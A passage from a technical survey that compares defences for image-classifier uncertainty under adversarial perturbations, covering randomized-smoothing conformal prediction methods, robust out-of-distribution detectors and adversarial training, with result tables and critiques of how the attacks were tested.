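### The average is only an estimate

The average over all possible draws of the noise has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues used 256 copies per image for the CIFAR datasets and 64 for ImageNet, and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. Without such a bound, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many copies.

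In 2024, Ge Yan, Yaniv Romano and Tsui-Wei Weng fixed this flaw with RSCP+, which adds a margin for the estimation error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. At 99.9% confidence, the error is at most 0.12 with 256 copies and 0.02 with 10,000. The user also calibrates for slightly more coverage than the target, to make up for the small chance that the error exceeds a margin.

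Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) recount in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that the corrected RSCP put every label in the prediction set. Yan and colleagues therefore also rescaled the score and combined it with training that favours small sets.

CAS fixes a different flaw in RSCP, which uses only the average of the noisy scores. An average of 0.60 can mean that 60% of the copies score 1 and the rest score 0, or that half score 0.5 and half score 0.7. RSCP's guarantee has to cover the first case, in which the clean average could be 0.40. In the second case, a perturbation of the same size can raise the share of copies scoring 0.5 from 50% to at most 69%, so the clean average is at least 0.56.

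CAS uses this by bounding the whole distribution of scores. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, bounds how far an attack could have shifted the share of copies scoring below each boundary, and calculates the most extreme average score consistent with those bounds. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image. On CIFAR-10, with a margin for estimation error, RSCP's sets grew to nearly all ten labels at large attack budgets, while CAS's sets stayed small.

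The margin still made CAS's sets much larger. In a test where an attacker could move every calibration image by up to 0.25, the average robust set had 4.48 labels without the margin and 7.32 with it. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that the sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000 copies. With 2,000 copies and a 90% target on ImageNet, CAS listed all 1,000 labels even on a network trained with noise. Untuned noise was therefore probably not the only reason CAS failed in the comparison with lip-rcp.

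### BinCP reduces each score to yes or no

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, needs about 150 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10. The prediction set contains every label whose nonconformity score is at most a cut-off $\tau$ on at least a share $p$ of the copies. In most of their experiments, they fixed $p$ at 0.6 and then used the calibration images to choose $\tau$, so that enough true labels scored at most $\tau$ on at least 60% of the copies.

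The share of supporting copies is an average over Gaussian noise, so the smoothing rule applies to it. With $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, the same calculation as before shows that an attack cannot reduce a share of 0.60 below 0.40. The robust set therefore accepts any label that at least 40% of the copies support. One calculation is enough for all images and labels because the 60% requirement is the same for all of them, whereas CAS has to compute at least one bound per calibration image.

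Yes-or-no answers also allow a smaller margin for estimation error, because counts have exact confidence intervals. If all 150 copies support a label, the 95% interval for the true share starts at 97.6%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 88.9%. BinCP also works with scores that have no fixed range, such as raw logits. For $\ell_1$ budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, a special kind of noise lets the user compute the share exactly, so no margin is needed.

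The estimates need a margin only because the certificate refers to the true share. On clean images, BinCP reaches its target coverage with any number of copies, because the estimates are equally noisy for calibration and test images, so the usual ranking argument still holds.

### RCP1 certifies the procedure

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) presents RCP1, a method that adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the incoming image, then runs the network once on each noisy image. It applies ordinary conformal prediction to the results with a stricter coverage target, without estimating a smoothed score.

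The noisy version of a clean test image is exchangeable with the noisy calibration images, because all of them received independent noise from the same distribution. If the user calibrates for a coverage of $1-\alpha'$, the prediction set contains the true label with at least that probability, averaged over the images and the noise.

Now hold everything fixed except the noise on the test image. The threshold is then a fixed number, and each draw of the noise either puts the true label in the set or leaves it out. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the label gets in. This is the average of a yes-or-no function over Gaussian noise, so a perturbation can reduce it to no less than

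$$c(\beta) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The value of $\beta$ varies from image to image and is unknown for any particular one, but its average is known to be at least $1-\alpha'$. To derive a guarantee from this bound, the proof uses the convexity of $c$ (its graph curves upwards), which implies that the average of $c(\beta)$ is at least $c$ evaluated at the average $\beta$.

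For example, take $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$ and suppose $\beta$ is 1 for half the images and 0.8 for the other half, so the average is 0.9. The worst attack leaves the first value at 1 and lowers the second to 0.63, for an average of 0.82. If every image had a $\beta$ of 0.9, coverage could fall to 0.78. Variation between images cannot make coverage worse than in this uniform case, which the user can calculate.

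It remains to choose $\alpha'$ so that the worst case still meets the real target of $1-\alpha$:

$$1-\alpha' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

To get 90% coverage under an attack with $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, the user calibrates for 96.3% coverage. The method needs no access to the weights and works with any score.

#### A promise about averages

RSCP, CAS and BinCP guarantee that, apart from sampling errors, the robust set for the attacked image contains the true label whenever the ordinary set for the clean image does. RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over images and fresh noise, not for individual images.

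The attacker must therefore choose the perturbation without knowing the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that an attacker can break the coverage if the noise is fixed. Software that reused the same noise for every image would be open to an ordinary attack on the network with that noise added. An attacker who can submit a perturbed image repeatedly can also keep trying until a set omits the true label. If the set contains the label 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten sets omits it.

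The randomness also affects honest users, who may get different sets when they submit the same photograph twice. In tests on CIFAR-10, RCP1's sets varied considerably more than those of BinCP with 150 copies.

#### The price in labels

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured set sizes on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a 90% target under attack and a residual network trained on noisy images:

| $\ell_2$ budget | Coverage, noise 0.25 | Labels, noise 0.25 | Coverage, noise 0.5 | Labels, noise 0.5 |
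|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 93.6% | 2.16 | 92.1% | 2.68 |
| 0.12 | 96.1% | 2.65 | 93.7% | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 99.0% | 4.18 | 96.6% | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 10 | 99.0% | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Ordinary prediction sets on CIFAR-10 contain between one and two labels, so protection against a perturbation of 0.25 at least doubles their size. Compared with weaker noise, stronger noise enlarges the sets more when protecting against small perturbations and less when protecting against large ones.

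The sets contained all ten labels partly because the calibration sets were small. With noise of 0.5 and a budget of 0.75, the user has to calibrate for 99.7% coverage, which takes at least 369 images. The experiment used about 205, too few for any finite threshold, so every label went into the set. The requirement grows quickly with the budget. At the same noise level, covering an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.7) would take about a million calibration images.

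On ImageNet, RCP1's sets averaged 14 labels at a budget of 0.06, and 43% of them had five labels or fewer. lip-rcp, which also uses one pass, averaged 111 labels at a third of that budget. The difference is partly due to the networks, since RCP1 can use any strong classifier and lip-rcp needs a 1-Lipschitz one. RCP1 also produced smaller sets than lip-rcp and VRCP on CIFAR-10, but that difference is also partly due to the networks, since RCP1 used a large pretrained vision transformer and a second network that removed the noise first.

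RCP1's sets are about as large as BinCP's when BinCP uses 64 to 128 copies. With more copies, BinCP's sets are smaller, so BinCP is the better choice if computing power allows.

Because the certificate concerns the probability of coverage, it also applies to tasks without a list of labels, such as predicting a number. A related version limits errors in image segmentation. Zargarbashi and colleagues marked the regions of street photographs that might contain pedestrians, aiming to miss at most 15% of the pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians occupied only 1.6% of the picture, but the marked area covered 19% without protection and 25% with protection against perturbations of 0.06.

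### Coverage for most perturbations

Protection against the worst perturbation may be stricter than necessary when nobody is attacking. In 2023, Subhankar Ghosh and colleagues proposed probabilistically robust conformal prediction, which is meant only to keep coverage at its target on average over the perturbations within the budget.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski describe this method as a "quantile of quantiles". For each calibration image, the user draws random perturbations and takes a high quantile of their scores, such as the value that 95% of the scores fall below. The threshold is a quantile of those values across images. The prediction sets are smaller than with a worst-case guarantee because rare, harmful perturbations have little effect on the threshold. The user can also choose how cautious to be.

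An attacker looks for those rare perturbations. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation typically has about 1/55 of its length in any given direction, while an attacker can put the whole length into the most harmful one. Suppose the score rises at a rate of 2 in that direction and hardly changes in the others. A random perturbation of length 0.125 then typically changes the score by about 0.005, while the attacker's changes it by 0.25. An attack can succeed even when nearly all perturbations are harmless, so this guarantee is better suited to camera noise than to an adversary.

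### ROSS and noisy OOD scores

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, May 2026) applies noise to OOD detection. Its method, ROSS, works with an existing detector and an already trained network, and assumes a score that is high for ordinary images and low for OOD ones. ROSS makes 25 copies of each image, adds noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 (about 25 brightness steps), and scores them all.

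It then computes the median $m$ of the scores and their median absolute deviation $d$, which is the median distance of the scores from $m$. Stoica and colleagues expect ordinary images to have more stable scores than OOD images, so ROSS gives a bonus for stability. Rewarding stability everywhere would be a mistake, however, because some OOD images have scores that are stable but low. The bonus therefore applies only above a value $s$, which 95% of held-out ordinary images exceed:

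$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}} = \min(s, m) + \max(0,\, m-s)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, $s = 0.6$ and $m = 0.8$, an image with a deviation of 0.01 scores 1.8, while one with a deviation of 0.1 scores 0.9.

The median seems to account for most of the combined score's performance. The bonus never moves an image from one side of $s$ to the other, so a detector with its threshold at $s$ flags the same images with or without it. On unattacked images, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the bonus raised the GEN detector's average AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7%. With fDBD, a detector based on the distance to the boundaries between classes, the median alone did slightly better than the combined score. The published attack results cover only the combined score.

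#### Results under attack

Stoica and colleagues used PGD with 40 steps and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. One attack raised the scores of OOD images and the other lowered the scores of ordinary images. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets. It includes PRO, an earlier method that perturbs each image to lower its score before making a decision:

| Detector | OOD scores raised, 4/255 | OOD scores raised, 8/255 | Ordinary scores lowered, 4/255 | Ordinary scores lowered, 8/255 |
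|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 25.1 | 3.8 | 48.7 | 27.9 |
| Softmax confidence with ROSS | 70.0 | 52.7 | 69.7 | 52.3 |
| fDBD | 43.5 | 17.9 | 58.9 | 35.5 |
| fDBD with PRO | 47.6 | 19.6 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 74.6 | 58.8 | 74.3 | 59.1 |

PRO helped mainly against attacks that lower scores, while ROSS helped about equally against attacks that lower scores and attacks that raise them. But at an attack budget of 8/255, even the best result was not far above guessing. On CIFAR-100, ROSS's AUROC at that budget was below 50% with every detector.

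Adding more noise for protection also lowered performance on unattacked images. With GEN and noise of 0.025, the AUROC was 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% when the attacker raised OOD scores with a budget of 8/255. With the standard noise of 0.1, the figures were 84.7% and 54.3%. With noise of 0.25, the AUROC was only 58.8% without an attack.

#### Did the attacker know about the noise?

In the main experiments, the attacker followed the gradient of the underlying detector's score and ignored the noise, the median and the bonus, so the attack was not adaptive.

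Stoica and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 using expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over random draws of the noise. With five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, this attack was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving the AUROC about 3 percentage points higher. They explain that gradients from noisy copies are imprecise and that, at such low noise, the detector's own gradient guides the attack better.

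That explanation is plausible, but an attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as well. The weaker result suggests that the search was poor, and averaging over more copies at each step might improve it. Taking the median does not by itself protect against gradient-based attacks, because with 25 copies the median is the score of the middle copy, which has a gradient like any other score.

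Stoica and colleagues claim only "empirical resistance" for ROSS, not a certificate. The smoothing rule does give a certificate for a median, but that certificate is useless at the budgets they test. With noise of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05, the true median under attack stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the clean image's noisy scores. Their smallest $\ell_\infty$ budget, 2/255, allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.43 on a CIFAR-10 image. The median could then move to a score that only about one in 150,000 noisy copies of the clean image exceeds.

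### What the extra passes cost

| Method | Forward passes per image | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP | 256 on CIFAR-10, 64 on ImageNet | Guarantee that ignores estimation error |
| RSCP+ | About 10,000 | Guarantee against the worst perturbation |
| CAS | 2,000 to 10,000 | Guarantee against the worst perturbation |
| BinCP | About 150 on CIFAR-10 | Guarantee against the worst perturbation |
| RCP1 | 1 | The same, on average over fresh noise |
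| ROSS | 25 | Resistance to the attacks tested |

BinCP needs 150 passes, compared with the 100 that Ledda and colleagues used for dropout and the five that an ensemble of five needs. A user who can run that many passes has no reason to choose a single-pass method for its speed. RCP1 is the only smoothing method in the table that preserves this speed advantage.

The gap is largest for big networks. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through a denoising network with 552 million weights and then a classifier with 305 million. On one H100 graphics processor, 1,000 images took 33 seconds with one noisy copy per image and 71 minutes with 128.

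For small networks, the delay can grow much less than the number of passes, because a graphics processor can handle many copies at once. Stoica and colleagues measured 9.6 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for softmax confidence alone and 11.4 milliseconds with ROSS, which uses 25 copies. The processor still does about 25 times as much work, so this advantage disappears when it is already busy with other images.

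## Training and calibrating on attacked data

The certified methods cover only small perturbations or produce large prediction sets. Adversarial training teaches the network using attacked images, but doesn't prove that it is robust. The trained network still runs once per image at normal speed. In conformal prediction, the defender can similarly attack the calibration images before choosing the threshold.

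### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Because each update changes the weights, PGD must search again for the next batch.

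This flattens the network around the training images. With a small $\ell_\infty$ budget, an attacker can move every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in its most harmful direction, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute slopes. If the loss has a slope of only 0.002 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 still lets the attacker raise it by about 0.19. To keep the attacked loss low, the network needs small slopes as well as the right answer.

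None of this proves that the finished network is robust. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and the training covers only one norm, one budget and the neighbourhoods of the training images. Training can also lower the loss by making the network's gradients misleading, so that the attack fails even though harmful perturbations still exist.

### Whether protecting the label protects the uncertainty

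In their 2024 paper, Ledda and colleagues argue that a network trained to resist misclassification also resists attacks on its uncertainty, so no special defence is necessary. Their theory assumes two classes, unlimited data and an equilibrium in which the network can no longer improve against the attacker. Let $z$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class A. Ordinary training then makes the network's output equal to $z$. If an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by $\beta$, the loss for an output $\alpha$ becomes

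$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and its minimum lies at $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best output is 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident.

Ledda and colleagues infer that the uncertainty span shrinks at both ends. With two classes, entropy is highest on the boundary between them, so an image that the attacker cannot push across the boundary cannot reach the maximum. At the low end, the attacker has to reduce entropy by more because it starts higher.

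The argument has gaps. It treats $\beta$ as fixed, although the training is meant to reduce it. It also requires that the same image sometimes carry one label and sometimes the other. If an image always belongs to class A, only the first term of the loss remains, and this term keeps falling as $\alpha$ rises to 1. With ten classes, higher entropy also doesn't always mean that an image is closer to the decision boundary. An image halfway between two classes, with a probability of 0.5 for each, has an entropy of 0.69. An image with 0.4 for one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine has an entropy of 1.99, yet its predicted label hasn't changed.

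The experiments support the claim better. Ledda and colleagues attacked 15 CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained networks. They used 150 steps of PGD, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Excluding one network they considered unreliable to test, the average span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, which is 15% to 40% of the highest possible entropy if they used natural logarithms. On ImageNet it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, or 20% to 33%. The comparison included no network trained without adversarial examples, so it does not measure how much adversarial training narrowed the span.

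Resistance to misclassification predicted the span poorly. The network with the narrowest reliable span classified 52.5% of attacked images correctly, while the one with the widest classified 63.9% correctly. The narrowest span also came with underconfidence on clean images, where that network's accuracy exceeded its confidence by about 39 percentage points on average. Most of the other networks were underconfident too. Even after an overconfidence attack, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident, compared with four of the eight ImageNet networks.

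### Inputs that the training never saw

Adversarial training flattens the loss around ordinary images, so there is no reason to expect the same protection around OOD inputs. Ledda and colleagues tested this on six of the CIFAR-10 networks. They lowered the entropy of 800 handwritten digits and of 800 CIFAR-100 images from ten classes that the networks had not learned, and left the CIFAR-10 images alone. (The caption of their results calls this an underconfidence attack, but raising the entropy of OOD images would have helped detection.) These are the AUROC figures in per cent, with Ledda and colleagues' labels for the networks:

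| Network | Average span on CIFAR-10 | New classes, no attack | New classes, 8/255 | Digits, no attack | Digits, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C13 | 0.35 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 60.2 | 54.1 |
| C6 | 0.37 | 83.6 | 67.4 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| C5 | 0.38 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 59.9 |
| C4 | 0.56 | 83.0 | 67.6 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| C9 | 0.56 | 81.8 | 64.2 | 72.4 | 63.5 |
| C14 | 0.92 | 84.0 | 34.8 | 94.3 | 91.4 |

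Five of the networks stayed above 50% in every test. Ledda and colleagues contrast this with undefended networks, where a small attack budget can make OOD inputs look more certain than any ordinary image. Some protection therefore extends beyond the training data, but the span on ordinary images is a poor predictor of it. C14 had the widest span and was by far the best at detecting digits, but it was by far the worst at detecting the attacked new classes.

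Networks with narrow spans were poor at detecting digits even without an attack, although digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. This is probably because these networks already have low confidence on ordinary images, so unfamiliar images can't stand out much. Ledda and colleagues instead attribute the poor detection to using entropy as the score, because entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

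Other tests of adversarial training gave mixed results. It helped Zeng and colleagues' ensembles reject attacked images of house numbers, but Kopetzki and colleagues saw only a minor effect on Dirichlet networks.

#### The cost on unaltered images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images and may weaken ordinary OOD detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their ImageNet training. They ran 21 detectors on eight sets of unattacked OOD images.

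Among networks with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2%, detection improved as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks below that level were adversarially trained. Among networks above it, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08. Neither trend is visible in the correlation across all 56 networks, which was only 0.04.

In the lower range, detectors based on softmax confidence degraded much more than those based on nearest-neighbour distances as accuracy fell. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training compresses the differences between logits, on which confidence scores depend. A user who needs an adversarially trained network may therefore do better with a distance score, at least when nobody attacks the score itself.

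### Attacking outliers during training

A defender can also train on attacked OOD inputs. The usual method adds outlier images to the training data, searches around each one for the perturbation that makes the network most confident, and trains the network to stay uncertain on the perturbed images. ACET, whose robustness varied so much between training runs, uses this method.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) describes ATOM as a pioneer among such methods. It also reports a 2022 finding by Azizmalayeri and colleagues that attacks on both ordinary and OOD images greatly reduced detection accuracy. They responded with ATD, which trains a separate discriminator on attacked images of both kinds. ATOM and ATD both need a large outside collection of images, and the comparison used photographs of food.

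Li and colleagues' own method, SaGD, does not use outliers. It is designed to tell attacked ordinary images apart from OOD ones, whereas many detectors flag both. The network maps images into two curved feature spaces, and the detector measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image. During training, an attack called Jitter, whose objective includes random noise, perturbs the images to push the network's output away from the correct label.

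The "sharpness-aware" part concerns the weights rather than the pixels. When a network trains on attacked images, a small change in the weights can raise the loss steeply. Each training step therefore moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights for which the loss stays low under small changes.

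The comparison used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps. These are AUROC figures in per cent, averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 88.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| ATD | 94.2 | 79.6 | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| SaGD | 95.8 | 94.7 | 87.3 | 88.1 |

Training on attacked images accounted for most of SaGD's resistance. Without it, the AUROC under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell to 78.7%. Most of the other training attacks gave much worse results than Jitter. At twice the attack budget, the false-positive rate doubled while the AUROC fell by about seven points, so AUROC alone would have substantially understated the loss in performance.

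These figures probably overstate SaGD's robustness. On CIFAR-100, it detected OOD images slightly better under attack than without one. PGD and the other four attacks came from a standard toolbox for changing a classifier's label, and their objective doesn't include the nearest-neighbour distance. In the same PGD test on CIFAR-10, an undefended Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 73.6%. Borji, who allowed much larger changes, evaded such a detector completely once the attack included the distance. Until someone attacks SaGD's own score, its lead over ATD shows only that it resists label attacks.

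### Prediction sets at standard attack strength

Early work on robust conformal prediction used very small attack budgets. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR images is 0.5, four times the 0.125 used by Gendler and colleagues. At the usual budget, ordinary networks had good coverage, but their prediction sets were useless because they contained nearly every class. On clean images, the sets averaged 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues presumably attacked the calibration images too, since a threshold from clean images would have kept the sets small and let coverage collapse.

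RSCP's sets were just as uninformative at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction needs adversarial training to be of any use in such conditions. They tested three versions of it under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Besides the standard version, they used TRADES, which trades accuracy on clean images against agreement between clean and attacked predictions, and MART, which gives some training images more weight than others. Caltech256 contains photographs of everyday objects and CUB200 photographs of birds. Each cell gives the average number of labels and the accuracy under attack:

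| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 2.5 labels, 47.8% | 14.3 labels, 24.9% | 23.7 labels, 43.4% | 17.8 labels, 23.3% |
| TRADES | 2.5 labels, 50.5% | 12.2 labels, 26.3% | 22.8 labels, 43.7% | 22.3 labels, 22.3% |
| MART | 3.1 labels, 48.7% | 15.3 labels, 27.4% | 28.9 labels, 44.6% | 25.0 labels, 24.0% |

Coverage was between 91% and 96% throughout. On all four datasets, MART was more accurate than standard adversarial training but produced larger prediction sets. TRADES produced larger sets only on CUB200, although Liu and colleagues say that it, like MART, was more accurate but produced larger sets.

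They attribute large sets to high entropy and to true labels that rank low among the probabilities. To address this, they add 0.3 times the entropy to the training loss and give more weight to images whose true label has a promising rank. They report smaller sets on all four datasets.

Liu and colleagues' remedy lowers the entropy to make the sets informative, but according to Ledda and colleagues, high entropy makes an adversarially trained network hard to push into overconfidence. Neither group tested whether a network can have both small sets and a narrow uncertainty span.

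Another option is to train the model directly against attacks that enlarge its prediction sets, as in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, which introduced the Optimal Size Attack.

### Calibrating on attacked images

Calibration on attacked data needs no change to the network. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Xunlei Qian and Yue Xing attack every calibration image with a chosen strength $\epsilon_{\text{cal}}$, compute the threshold from the resulting scores, and then test on images attacked with an unknown strength $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$. Coverage returns to its target if the calibration and test attacks use the same method and strength.

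When the strengths differ, the error depends on how fast the attack raises the true label's score and on how many scores lie near the threshold. Let $s$ be the rise in the score per unit of attack strength, and $g$ the density of true-label scores at the threshold. For small attacks, if calibration and test images respond equally,

$$\text{coverage} \approx 1-\alpha - g\,s\,(\epsilon_{\text{test}}-\epsilon_{\text{cal}})$$

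A stronger calibration attack raises the threshold, so more labels enter the sets and coverage rises. A stronger test attack lowers coverage.

Suppose each extra brightness step of attack raises the scores by 0.01, and 1% of the images have a true-label score in each interval of 0.01 near the threshold. Every step of difference between the two strengths then changes coverage by one percentage point. With a 90% target and a calibration strength of eight steps, coverage stays between 87% and 93% for test attacks of 5 to 11 steps. With a calibration strength of 16 steps, the range moves to 13 to 19 and keeps its length. (The published theorem counts the difference between the two strengths twice, which halves the predicted range but leaves its direction of movement the same.)

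An experiment with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks fits this picture well. After calibration at 8/255, coverage was between 87% and 93% for every tested attack from 2/255 to 11/255. After calibration at 16/255, coverage was in the same range for every tested attack from 11/255 to 20/255. But the prediction sets gave the user very little information, because they contained on average about 8 of the ten labels after calibration at 8/255 and 8.5 after calibration at 16/255.

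Adversarial training made the sets much smaller. The table shows coverage and set size after calibration at 8/255, for networks that Qian and Xing trained with different attack strengths:

| Training strength | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, 8/255 | Coverage, 14/255 | Labels at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
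| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

The theory fails in the last two rows, where coverage rises as the test attack gets stronger and is lowest on weakly attacked images. For these two networks, a stronger calibration attack also lowered coverage instead of raising it.

The attack is the likely cause. Qian and Xing used the single-step fast gradient sign method throughout because it takes little enough computation to test many combinations of strengths. A network can learn to recognise the pattern that one large step leaves on an image, which makes strongly attacked images easy to classify. With training at 12/255 and both other strengths at 16/255, the prediction sets averaged 1.03 labels and contained the true label 89.9% of the time, so the network must have classified nearly 90% of the attacked images correctly. The most robust CIFAR-10 network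 in Ledda and colleagues' collection reached 71% accuracy against attacks half as strong. PGD would probably reduce the network's accuracy far more.

With this calibration, coverage also depends on the attacker's method. An attacker who takes several steps within the same budget can raise the scores further than the calibration attack did, and the test images are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. The weakest test attack was 2/255, so the experiment did not measure coverage on unaltered images, but the trend suggests it would be below 70% for the two strongly trained networks.

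### Evidential adversarial training

In July 2026, Sournac and colleagues examined whether adversarially trained networks can identify which of their answers to withhold. They compared six established training methods with their own, EV-AT, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same networks, image augmentations and attacks for each method.

EV-AT trains a Dirichlet network. For every clean image, PGD looks for a perturbation that changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters $\alpha$ as much as possible. The loss then combines an evidential loss on the clean image with a penalty on that change:

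$$L_{\text{evidential}}(\alpha, y) + \lambda\, D\left(\log\alpha,\; \log\alpha^{\text{adv}}\right)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Working with logarithms limits changes in both the total $\alpha_0$ and the class probabilities. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, $\alpha_0$ changes by at most about 11% and each class probability by at most about 22%. The training does not guarantee such a limit for any particular image, but without the penalty, the average of clean and attacked accuracy fell from 71.5% to 20.1%.

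To measure selective behaviour, Sournac and colleagues use AUGRC. At each acceptance rate, this takes the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, and it averages that share over all rates. Lower is better. The score also depends on accuracy, because a less accurate network has more errors to reject. If a share $e$ of the predictions is wrong, a random ranking scores $e/2$ and a perfect one $e^2/2$. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation and AutoAttack at 8/255, and its last column contains the perfect score for each accuracy. AWP is an addition that also perturbs the weights during training, and IKL-AT uses a refined measure of the difference between clean and attacked outputs:

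| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| Standard with AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7 | 10.0 |

EV-AT had the best AUGRC and the best clean accuracy. IKL-AT was slightly more accurate under attack but ranked its errors less well, which supports the claim that models with higher robust accuracy do not always have better uncertainty estimates. Standard adversarial training came closest to the AUGRC that a perfect ranking would give at its accuracy, so its AUGRC was weaker because it made more mistakes.

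All six methods were much closer to a perfect ranking than to a random one, which would have scored between 22 and 24. AutoAttack is designed to produce wrong labels, not confident ones, so the errors were comparatively easy to reject. EV-AT trains on perturbations that target the evidence, but the PGD and AutoAttack tests targeted accuracy. An attack that changes the label and then lowers the entropy, like the one Feng and colleagues used on Bayesian networks, would be a harder test.

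### How to judge these defences

The studies differ in what their attackers tried to achieve, and this limits what each result can support:

| Study | Target of the attack | Budgets for the uncertainty results | Tests on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledda and colleagues | Entropy, in both directions | One per dataset, two for OOD inputs | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Predicted label | 8/255, others with PGD only | Yes |
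| Liu and colleagues | Predicted label | 8/255 for the trained networks | Yes |
| Qian and Xing | True label's score, in one step | 2/255 to 22/255 | No |
| Sournac and colleagues | Predicted label | One per norm | Yes |

A convincing test attacks the score the system uses. Against a nearest-neighbour detector, the attack should target the distance. Against a prediction set, it should try both to remove the true label and to add wrong ones. The attacker should also try perturbations made on another network, because misleading gradients can make a direct attack fail. Ledda and colleagues marked one network's span of 0.15 as unreliable for this reason, even though it was the narrowest in their comparison.

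Testing several budgets helps expose a broken attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no defence can work at that budget. If a detector still separates the images, the attack has failed to find a perturbation that exists.

The direction of an attack matters because a defence can work against attacks in one direction but not the other. For example, an underconfident network may resist overconfidence attacks but still be easy to trick into false alarms. Robustness figures should always be reported with clean performance, because a network that ignores its input has an uncertainty span of zero but is useless.
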